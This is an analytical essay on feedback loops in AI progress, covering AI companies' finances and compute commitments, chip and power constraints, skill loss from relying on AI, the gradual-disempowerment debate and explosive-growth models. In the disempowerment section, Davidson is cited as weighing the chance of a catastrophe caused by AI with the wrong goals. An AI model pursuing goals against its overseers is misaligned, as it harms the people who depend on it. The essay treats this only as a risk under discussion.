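Most of the net loss, $72.4 billion, is an accounting charge that took no cash out of the company. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. The adjusted result leaves out pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter likewise leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

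### Customers' money and investors' money

Cash flow is the best guide to whether revenue or expectations finance the loop. By that measure, Anthropic had begun to fund itself by mid-2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. The development spending equals about 60 per cent of the company's revenue, so revenue is clearly helping to pay for research compute.

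OpenAI depends much more on investors. Its adjusted loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion means that it had costs of about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, down from about $2.50 in the second quarter. More than half the money to cover those costs had to come from sources other than revenue.

Anthropic also continues to raise money from investors. In November, it received about $91.6 billion from selling shares to the public and another $26.0 billion from selling shares at the same price to a group of technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). Before expenses, the two sales brought in about seven times its revenue for the first half of the year.

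Investors can make the loop much stronger than customers alone would. Suppose a company's revenue rises by 10 per cent, and investors, now expecting its growth to last longer, supply enough money for it to spend 20 per cent more on chips. Its spending on chips then rises by 2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in revenue. If 1 per cent more compute still brings 0.5 per cent more revenue, the strength of the loop is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the threshold.

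Spending cannot outgrow revenue indefinitely, because investors would never get their money back. A revenue shortfall can also force a proportionally larger cut in spending. For example, a company whose revenue is 10 per cent lower than expected may have to cut its spending by 20 per cent.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

A loop financed by revenue breaks when revenue drops and costs do not. Suppose a company earns $100, owes $70 for compute it has already ordered and has other costs of $20. Its profit is $10. If customers spend 20 per cent less, it loses $10 and can no longer afford more compute, or perhaps even the compute it has ordered.

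Anthropic is exposed to this risk. Kahn reports that the company has committed to spend at least $475 billion on future cloud computing, much of which it must pay even if its customers use little. Chip leases raise the total to as much as $750 billion. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers were under contract for about $10.8 billion of future business, about 2 per cent of Anthropic's cloud commitments.

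The $475 billion total would be less alarming if Anthropic kept growing. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to $95 billion a year, though the actual schedule may be quite different. The company's third-quarter revenue corresponds to about $68 billion a year, and one more quarter of similar growth would bring that to about $100 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company also had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic has tried to sign customers to multiyear contracts that offer lower prices in exchange for fixed minimum payments.

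Price competition speeds up the adoption loop but leaves less money for the investment loop. When demand elasticity is close to one, revenue stays roughly the same after a price cut, but the company needs more chips to serve the added demand. Anthropic warns investors that it may have to cut its prices, and OpenAI has already cut some of its own aggressively.

### When expectations change

A loop financed by investors' expectations can break even if use of AI does not change. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, not the $68 billion that news outlets had reported in August. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell by 8 per cent that day, Oracle's by 5.5 per cent and Nvidia's by 2.9 per cent. Most of the gap between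 the two revenue figures came from how partner sales were counted, and customers had not paid any less.

The news in December was more substantial, because OpenAI's revenue had actually stopped growing. *“钱”途未卜？* (卓 and 陈, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 7.8 per cent and the Nasdaq index by 2.4 per cent on 4 December. Investors were also reacting to a hostile Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive, so the news about OpenAI explains only part of the fall. Shares in energy companies and building contractors that work on data centres fell too.

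Lower share prices make raising money more expensive, because a company has to sell a larger stake to get the same sum, but they do not halt construction immediately. OpenAI was already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after reducing its target.

OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, enough to cover about three years of losses at the third-quarter rate, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of The Wall Street Journal's reporting. The same report puts the company's compute commitments at about $750 billion up to the end of the decade. Spread over four years, the yearly amount is nearly four times its present annualised revenue. OpenAI's cash can cover a bad year or two, but it can meet these commitments only with much higher revenue or new investors.

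If an AI company failed, its data centres and chips would still exist, and competitors could rent them cheaply. The failure would slow later growth in computing power, because companies would order fewer new data centres.

### Capital spending and chips

Most of the building is in the hands of companies much larger than OpenAI or Anthropic. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives their plans for capital spending, which means spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment:

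| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| Together | up to $740 billion |

The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so their spending is growing by as much as 80 per cent in a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue at a yearly rate of about $108 billion in the third quarter, or 15 per cent of the planned total. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the four companies also sell their own AI services and use chips to run search engines, advertising and online shops. But it shows that AI revenue cannot yet pay for the build-out. Profits from older businesses have paid for much of it.

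Those profits no longer cover the spending at some companies. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta have negative free cash flow, meaning their operations bring in less cash than they spend on new assets. They can borrow, but lenders will want to know who is going to use the data centres.

The $3 trillion is Bloomberg's count of future spending commitments by these four companies and Oracle. It includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is not comparable with one year's capital spending. Adding it to the commitments of OpenAI and Anthropic could count the same data centre twice. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least $390 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and the cloud companies build partly because of such promises. Anthropic's customers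 can leave at short notice, but Anthropic is committed to its suppliers for years, and some of those suppliers have signed leases for decades.

Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at this rate, growth in the world's total stock of AI chips will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year. Capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better suited to that work. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow too.

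If the investment loop were above the threshold, compute should grow at a rising rate, but so far the rate has fallen. This is good evidence that the loop hasn't produced self-sustaining acceleration, though a strong loop could still be held back by chip factories that cannot expand fast enough. Prices partly fit this second possibility, as Todd found that the rent for AI chips rose by 30 per cent in four months in early 2026, after years of decline.

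When chip rents rise by 30 per cent, an AI company with a fixed budget gets 23 per cent less compute, which slows it down. The owner of the chips also earns 30 per cent more from them, and so has a reason to order more. The company loses compute immediately, but the extra chips arrive only after factories have made them and builders have finished the data centres to house them.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

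AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. These technology companies all make, design or rent out chips, so they stand to gain when Anthropic buys more compute. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, capefearadvisors reports.

Critics call such deals circular. Suppose a chip maker buys $1 billion of shares in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $1 billion more in sales, and its share price may rise, although none of that money came from the AI company's customers. In effect, the chip maker has swapped chips for shares. If demand for AI collapses, it loses the value of those shares and its future sales at the same time.

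Circular finance on this scale can exaggerate demand, but it could not sustain the build-out without outside money. The seven companies supplied about a fifth of what the November sales raised, and the public bought the rest at the same price. Their $26.0 billion would cover about 5 per cent of Anthropic's cloud commitments. The scale of this finance matters more than the usual defence of it, which is that suppliers have always given credit to promising customers and know the industry better than most investors.

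### Electric power and local opposition

AI companies with money to spend on computing power must still wait for grid connections. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment in Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, could draw 946 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 800,000 American homes. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and each new generation of chips does 40 per cent more work per watt, demand for electricity from AI chips grows about 1.8-fold a year. Few power grids have ever had to expand nearly that fast.

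The price of electricity is a smaller obstacle than its supply. Todd estimates that renting an H100, a common Nvidia chip, costs about $2 an hour. Including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the chip uses a little over a kilowatt, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 13 cents an hour. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of compute by only 6 or 7 per cent. AI companies can outbid most other users, build their own generators or move to places with spare power, so a shortage is more likely to delay them than to stop them.

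Data centres that outbid their neighbours can provoke political opposition. People who live near a planned data centre may expect higher electricity bills, noise and pressure on water supplies, and can object to permits. Developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first quarter of 2026 amid local opposition. By November, OpenAI had started a campaign to change voters' view of data centres, The Straits Times reported. Local opposition forms a balancing loop, because each new data centre gives more people a reason to oppose the next.

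It is hard to tell from the number of cancelled projects how much the cancellations slow the growth of compute, because projects can range from a small building to a campus the size of Colossus 2. A developer who gives up in one county may also build in the next, or in another country. Moving would delay the project by a year or two, which matters because construction is already the slowest part of the loop.

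### Whether spending can outgrow the economy

The size of the world economy sets a simpler limit. If the four largest spenders kept increasing their capital spending by 80 per cent a year, it would reach 5 per cent of today's world output (roughly $120 trillion) by 2030 and exceed all of it in 2035. Spending growth would have to slow well before then. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly list capital and economic growth, along with power, as possible constraints on compute. Models may still improve after that point, but companies could no longer improve them by multiplying their spending every year.

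One reply is that compute can grow even if spending does not. If chips keep getting cheaper at their historical rate, a constant budget would buy 43 per cent more compute each year, though this is considerably slower than today's 2.5-fold annual growth. A second reply is that capital spending of $740 billion is about 0.6 per cent of world output, so it could grow several times over before the size of the economy limited it, provided investors were willing to wait for their returns.

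AI could raise this limit by enlarging the economy, but this investment loop at the scale of GDP is very weak today. Its strength equals the machines' share of income, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. Even if AI chips and data centres earn 1 per cent of world income, the loop's strength is only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the example company. Customers may gain more from AI than they pay for it, which would make the loop stronger, but it would have to be many times stronger before the world economy could finance compute growth near the present rate.

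A single AI company can grow much faster than this because it draws money from the rest of the economy. As AI companies grow, the rest of the economy becomes smaller relative to them, so their loop must weaken towards the strength of the loop in the economy as a whole, unless AI has by then taken over enough of the world's work to make the two about equally strong.

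## How reliance on AI makes it harder to stop using it

Many of Anthropic's customers can cancel at short notice, but whether they could still do their work without AI has little to do with their contracts.

Reliance on AI means that people who stop using it are worse off than if they had never started. Suppose an accountant needs ten hours for a monthly report, or four with AI, and stops using AI after two years. If she now needs thirteen hours because she has forgotten how the figures fit together, the extra three hours result from her reliance. If she needed only ten, she would be no worse off than a colleague who never used AI.

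That loss can be worth accepting. The accountant saved 144 hours over the two years, and if practice brings her back to ten hours within six months, she loses at most 18 hours. Reliance is a more serious problem when a skill takes years to recover or when nobody is left to teach it.

A person or company relies on AI when they can't work well without it. A programmer can spend 20 hours a week with an AI agent without relying on it, if they still write good code on their own. A company may distrust its AI-written software and still rely on it, because it can't operate without it. Reliance on AI also differs from being tied to one supplier. A three-year contract makes it expensive to leave a supplier, but only until the contract ends. Developers on OpenRouter switch between models within weeks, but they may still rely heavily on having some AI model.

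Here is the test applied to four cases:

| Case | Cost of going back, apart from losing the tool | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | A few weeks of practice in written arithmetic | Slight |
| Navigation app | Months of learning streets that the driver would otherwise know | Moderate |
| Code base written mostly by AI | Engineers must first study code that nobody has read | Strong |
| Firm that no longer hires beginners | Years of training before there are new experts | Strong |

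If the code base has 500,000 lines and an engineer can learn 1,000 lines a day, one engineer would need more than two years to learn it all. Engineers who had written it themselves would already know much of it. The firm without beginners can hire experts from its competitors, but only if those competitors have kept training people.

### How skills, staff and systems change

Skills fade without practice. Suppose a programmer has ten kinds of task, which take 12, 16, 20 minutes and so on up to 48 without help. With AI, each takes 30 minutes, including checking, so the programmer gives AI the five that take longer than 30 minutes unaided. If lack of practice then makes all unaided work 10 per cent slower, the 28-minute task takes almost 31 minutes and goes to AI too. Using AI has weakened the programmer's skills, which has led to more use of AI. The loop in this example is weak, because the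 next task moves to AI only once unaided work is 25 per cent slower than at the start. The loop ends when there are no tasks left to hand over.

The supply of trained people changes more slowly. A hypothetical firm has 40 experts, of whom four leave each year, and it hires four beginners a year, who need five years to become experts. If it stops hiring beginners, it still has 40 experts five years later, because those already in training replace the experts who leave. If the firm then notices the problem and starts hiring again, it loses four experts a year for the five years it takes to train the new beginners, and ends up with 20.

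People can also end up responsible for systems they can't maintain on their own. Anthropic found that, in coding agent sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs met its strictest test of success 29 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for software workers. A lawyer who never knew how to program loses no skill by using the agent to build a program that flags missing clauses in contracts, but her office may come to depend on software that nobody there can repair without AI.

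Finally, standards and contracts adjust to AI's speed. A translation agency might promise delivery within a day, at a price based on that speed. Even if its translators are as good as ever, it then can't go back to working by hand without breaking its contracts or losing customers to faster agencies.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

In the last example, the agency is stuck partly because of what other agencies do. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, shows the general problem. If each technology improves as more people adopt it, chance events can lock an economy into one that may not be the best. The simplest example in Arthur's 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, is an island that has just received its first cars. Drivers may start on either side of the road, but once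 a large enough majority uses one side, everyone else does too.

The payoffs in the following example come from a version of the model in Puffert's *Path Dependence*. New firms open one after another and organise their work around either AI or trained people. Half of them are better suited to AI and half to people. A firm earns 10 points with the method that suits it and 8 with the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier firm that chose the same method. (More AI users mean better tools, and more employers of trained people mean better schools and more experienced applicants.)

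At first, each firm chooses what suits it, and chance decides which method gets ahead. Once AI leads by more than 20 firms, every new firm earns more with AI. Suppose that after 100 firms, 70 have chosen AI and 30 have chosen people. The next firm faces these payoffs:

| Next firm | With AI | With trained people | With trained people, had all 100 chosen them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better suited to AI | 17 | 11 | 18 |
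| Better suited to people | 15 | 13 | 20 |

The last two columns show reliance across an industry. A firm that doesn't use AI earns 7 points less than it would if the other firms had never started using AI, even if it has kept all its skills.

A subsidy of less than 2 points for training people would achieve nothing here. A subsidy of 2 to 6 points would lead the half of firms better suited to people to choose them, but the other half would still choose AI, so the government would have to keep paying. Only a subsidy of more than 6 points would start to close the gap. Arthur also found that expectations can make the problem worse. Students who expect firms to stop hiring programmers will study something else, and firms will then struggle to find programmers.

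The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people can see such traps coming, and that whoever owns the better technology can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replies that nobody knows a new technology's payoffs in advance. AI adds a further difficulty because nobody owns the alternative, which is human skill. AI companies can sell at a loss to win customers, but a firm that pays to train beginners may lose them to a competitor.

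Lock-in can also be nearly harmless. In one account of the QWERTY keyboard, typing schools taught it, so offices bought it, and more people then learned it. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies in which the Dvorak keyboard is at most 2 to 6 per cent more efficient, which is hardly enough to justify retraining. In Arthur's model, each firm keeps its first choice, but real firms can reconsider.

### Doctors after working with AI

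Some of the best evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland carried out without AI, in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or seasonal changes could explain part of the fall.

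A later Norwegian trial measured what happened after AI was gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
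| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary. Those doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, and may have searched the screen less actively out of habit. In another study, doctors' eyes moved less when AI was marking growths for them. Such a habit could disappear soon after doctors stop using AI, but it could still lead them to miss growths on the day the system fails.

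The Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden some loss. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

AI may even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

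### Learning with AI assistance

Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skills that experienced workers risk losing. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. It averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the other group, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*.

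The way people used AI seemed to matter a great deal:

| How participants used AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Handed over more and more of the work | 22 minutes | 35% |
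| Had it find and fix their errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

The participants chose these methods themselves, so good learners may have asked better questions. Some of the groups were also tiny. The overall gap is more reliable because it comes from random assignment. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it had to work through its own errors. But the quiz came right after the tasks, and people who kept using the library for months might catch up.

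A logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), provides evidence for part of the reliance loop. Participants asked AI for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. This may be because weaker players were more likely to ask in the first place. The experiment did not test whether people who have learned less then use more AI, which is the last link in the loop.

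People who do worse once AI is taken away have not always come to rely on it. Shen and Tamkin describe an earlier study of business consultants without technical training, who could do data analysis with AI but not without it afterwards. The researchers in that earlier study compared AI to an "exoskeleton". If the consultants were as good at data analysis afterwards as they had been before using AI, they had gained a temporary ability and lost nothing.

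Strong incentives to learn may also limit the damage. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to contests that ban AI. The results fit the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds select people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. An employer who looks only at AI-assisted work could not tell the two groups apart.

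Nobody knows how far these results apply to the workforce. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the large datasets on AI use show how people apply the skills they have, but little about whether they are learning new ones. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper acknowledges that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

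### Programmers who avoid working without AI

For its late-2025 trial, METR had trouble finding programmers willing to do half their work without AI. It ended up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Another compared doing too much work without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting "more used to taking an Uber".

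METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Its main explanation for their reluctance is that they expected AI to save them more time than before. That is a reason to prefer AI, but it doesn't show that they rely on it, since they may still be able to work just as well without it. To test for reliance, METR would have to check whether developers now work more slowly without AI than they did before they began using it.

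Reliance could also distort estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI raises people's output. Suppose a task takes ten hours without AI and five with it, an uplift of 2. If developers lose practice and need 12.5 hours without AI, the measured uplift rises to 2.5, even though the task still takes five hours with AI. The fairest comparison would be with similar developers who never adopted AI, but they are becoming hard to find.

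### Economic and political dependence

Whole societies could come to rely on AI too. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. They expect AI to outcompete people in almost every role, including in work, government and even companionship. Institutions have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. People's losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another until people can no longer reverse them.

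A government that raises most of its tax from wages has good reason to keep people in work. If AI companies later pay most of the tax, the government may care more about approving new data centres than protecting jobs, and those data centres would allow AI to replace more workers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that everyone whose income depends on AI could form a powerful political bloc in favour of expanding it.

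In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the case for a software intelligence explosion, disputes each part of the argument. On the economy, he replies that people who lose their wages can still own shares, and that governments can tax the income AI generates. But many people own little, and property is safe only if the state protects it. In an economy without jobs, someone who lived on dividends and lost their shares could not rebuild their savings by working.

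Davidson expects people to keep their influence over culture as long as they have the money, because they will choose what to watch and read even if AI produces it. This treats people's tastes as fixed, although films, news and social media help form them.

Davidson's objection about the state is stronger. He agrees that governments might neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but doubts that presidents and heads of AI companies would lose power too. They are few enough to coordinate, and could ask AI advisers where events were heading. He guesses that if AI does what people want, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. Defenders of the argument answer that leaders often serve the institutions they nominally control. For instance, Britain's tax authority works in the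 King's name, but he has little say over it. But British kings lost most of that say through war and revolution, so they are a poor example of leaders losing power gradually and without noticing.

Davidson also expects people to deal with problems as they appear. Jedlička similarly criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only reinforcing feedback and leaving out resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, as farm workers did in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Countries with stronger protection for workers may also follow a different path from the United States. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, so these cases are evidence that people resist, but weaker evidence that they succeed.

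Reliance weakens the argument that there will be time to respond, because reversing course can become harder while people are still deciding. The firm that stopped hiring beginners lost experts for five years after it corrected its mistake. Even so, Davidson's objections make it hard to see how everyone could lose power if AI does what people want. They are much less reassuring for ordinary citizens, because he considers it a real risk that they will lose influence to a small elite.

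### Whether reliance speeds up AI progress

Reliance mainly protects the demand for AI. The company in the earlier example had revenue of $100 and costs of $90, and it lost $10 when customers cut their spending by 20 per cent. If half of its revenue comes from customers who cannot manage without AI, and only the other customers cut their spending by 20 per cent, revenue falls by $10. The company then breaks even, so it can keep its chips and continue its research.

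Reliance can also make a temporary increase in AI use permanent. If investors subsidise low prices for two years and firms reorganise around AI in that time, many firms will keep using it when prices rise. Use then stays higher than it would have been, but reliance alone does not make it keep growing. Customers who cannot leave provide steady revenue, while faster progress requires growing revenue or better ideas.

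Captive customers might even slow progress, because a company can keep them without improving its product. This is unlikely while customers can easily switch suppliers. They rely on AI in general rather than on one company's product, so companies still have to compete for them.

### When skilled people are scarce

Reliance could slow AI research by reducing the number of people who can do what AI cannot. If every project needs human judgement in a fixed proportion, and 20 per cent fewer people can supply it, research output falls by 20 per cent however much AI labour is available. Shen and Tamkin found that AI users were worse at reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts. People need these skills to check AI's work, and human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

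When a coding session in Anthropic's data ran into trouble, experts met the strictest test of success 15 per cent of the time, and novices 4 per cent. Novices gave up on 19 per cent of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. But across all sessions, most of the benefit of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate knowledge. So in everyday programming, a shortage of competent people would do more harm than a shortage of experts, though frontier research may depend more on experts.

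AI companies would probably be late to notice a shortage of experienced people. They employ only thousands of researchers and can outbid hospitals, universities and most other firms for talent. Today's senior researchers also trained before AI could do much of their work. If beginners need five to ten years to develop good judgement, failing to train them in 2026 would leave a gap between 2031 and 2036. By then, AI may be able to make the same judgements. If so, the shortage would not slow AI research, but it would make everyone else more reliant on AI. If AI still cannot make those judgements, the shortage would slow AI research, acting as a balancing loop, and hiring more beginners then would take another five to ten years to help.

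## How the loops strengthen one another, and how fast

A shortage of trained researchers would take years to slow AI research, whereas a better model can speed it up within weeks. The loops also strengthen one another, because faster research gives AI companies better products to sell, and the revenue pays for chips for more research. Two loops can therefore sustain acceleration together even if each is too weak to do so alone.

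### Two weak loops

Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in the quality of AI software speeds up further software progress by 0.5 per cent, and that the same holds for AI chips. On its own, each would grow at a falling percentage rate. Now suppose that 1 per cent better chips also speed up software progress by 0.6 per cent, and that 1 per cent better software does the same for chip progress.

dA/dt = A^0.5 × B^0.6

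dB/dt = B^0.5 × A^0.6

If both start at the same level, they stay equal. A can then replace B in the first equation, which becomes dA/dt = A^1.1, and growth accelerates because the exponent is above one. With cross-effects of 0.3, the exponent is 0.8 and growth slows. In the table, the first doubling always takes one year:

| Own effect | Cross-effect | Combined strength | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling |
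|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 41% longer | 22.6 years |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 3.5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 6.4 months |

Real technologies seldom help each other equally, and the dominant eigenvalue then measures the combined strength of their effects. Suppose 1 per cent better chips speed up software progress by 1.2 per cent, but 1 per cent better software speeds up chip progress by only 0.3 per cent. Suppose also that a 1 per cent improvement in either technology speeds up its own progress by 0.5 per cent. If software is 2 per cent better and chips are 1 per cent better, software improves 2.2 per cent faster (0.5 × 2 + 1.2 × 1) and chips 1.1 per cent faster (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2). The percentage rise in speed is 1.1 times the percentage rise in level for both, so the dominant eigenvalue is 1.1. This is the exponent that applies once the technologies settle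 into the proportions in which they grow together.

Help in only one direction does not keep progress from slowing. If chips help software but software does not help chips, chip progress slows and software progress eventually slows with it, so the eigenvalue is 0.5 however much chips help software.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition of this kind, in which progress accelerates if three terms add up to more than one. The first term represents the research loop. The other two represent loops that run through the economy, in which AI revenue pays for training compute and data (the second term) or for experiments and running AI researchers (the third). Their estimate of 9 per cent per index point puts the first term at about 0.56. If an AI company's revenue rises by 0.5 per cent with every 1 per cent more compute, as in the earlier example, the second term is 0.5. The first two terms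 would then add up to about 1.06, which passes the threshold even without the third.

The 0.5 is invented, and applying the condition properly would require five more elasticities, for which there is little evidence. For the economy as a whole, the second term is probably closer to 0.01, so a single company could pass the threshold long before the economy did.

### Research fields that help one another

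Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy with several research sectors, including AI software and computer hardware. Progress in one sector can make research in the others more productive, and the economy's output funds research in all of them. They call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising.

In today's economy, output pays for more machines, but adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing returns. Once AI can do some of the workers' tasks, output can also pay for more labour, in the form of chips that run AI. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Using past returns to research, they calculate that this would happen if AI did only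 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector.

A simplified version of the model shows how the threshold can be so low. The amount of AI labour depends on the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the software. If AI does 13 per cent of all tasks, 1 per cent more AI labour raises research effort in every field by 0.13 per cent. The resulting progress depends on the return to research.

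For chips, the return has been very high. Investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. That is about twenty doublings of performance for just over four doublings of investment, or a return of almost five. For software, the return is roughly one. The table adds up the ways in which 1 per cent more AI labour leads to still more of it:

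| Route | Return | Contribution if AI does 13% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Research on chips | 5 | 0.65% |
| Research on AI software | 1 | 0.13% |
| Production, which pays for more chips | 1 | 0.13% |
| Research in the rest of the economy, which raises output | 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Together | 7.5 | about 1% |

The extra AI labour thus eventually reproduces itself in full, which is the threshold. Chip research accounts for two thirds of the total. Automating a task in chip research matters five times as much here as automating one in production, though Davidson and colleagues' article puts the ratio at about ten. If AI could do no chip research, the other routes would reach the threshold only when AI did 40 per cent of tasks.

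Growth speeds up well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

### A singularity within six years

In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. In the simplified version of the model, software research alone contributes 1.0, which only just reaches the threshold. The 5 per cent elsewhere adds about 0.33, mostly from chips.

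The result depends on several assumptions. The figures in the table come from the simplified version:

| Assumption | What changes if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Plentiful AI labour can always partly make up for scarce human labour | The loops weaken as AI labour grows, unless AI keeps taking over new tasks |
| The return to chip research stays near five | With a return of one, the general threshold rises from 13% to 29% of tasks |
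| The return to software research is about one | With a return of 0.6, the six-year scenario falls just below the threshold |
| Factories and power grids can expand fast enough | Growth takes longer to accelerate |

The first assumption matters most, because without it the loops could start above the threshold and still fade. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can remain explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, much as Tadepalli found for AI research. They also note that an economy only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity.

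The assumption about chips is also less secure than it looks from forty years of data. The return of almost five came from a whole industry developing new materials, machines and factories to make smaller transistors. AI that designs better circuits automates only part of that work.

There is some evidence that AI can help design chips. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had simplified a circuit for multiplying matrices, and that Google would use the simpler circuit in a coming generation of its AI chips. AlphaEvolve also made an important routine in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. These gains are tiny compared with a million-fold improvement.

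### Weak links

A 23 per cent gain that shrinks to 1 per cent is a small example of what Charles Jones calls weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what would happen if machines did some tasks infinitely well. The gain depends on the share of GDP that goes to those tasks today, s, and on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ:

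GDP afterwards ÷ GDP before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that work people could do remotely at a computer makes up about a third.

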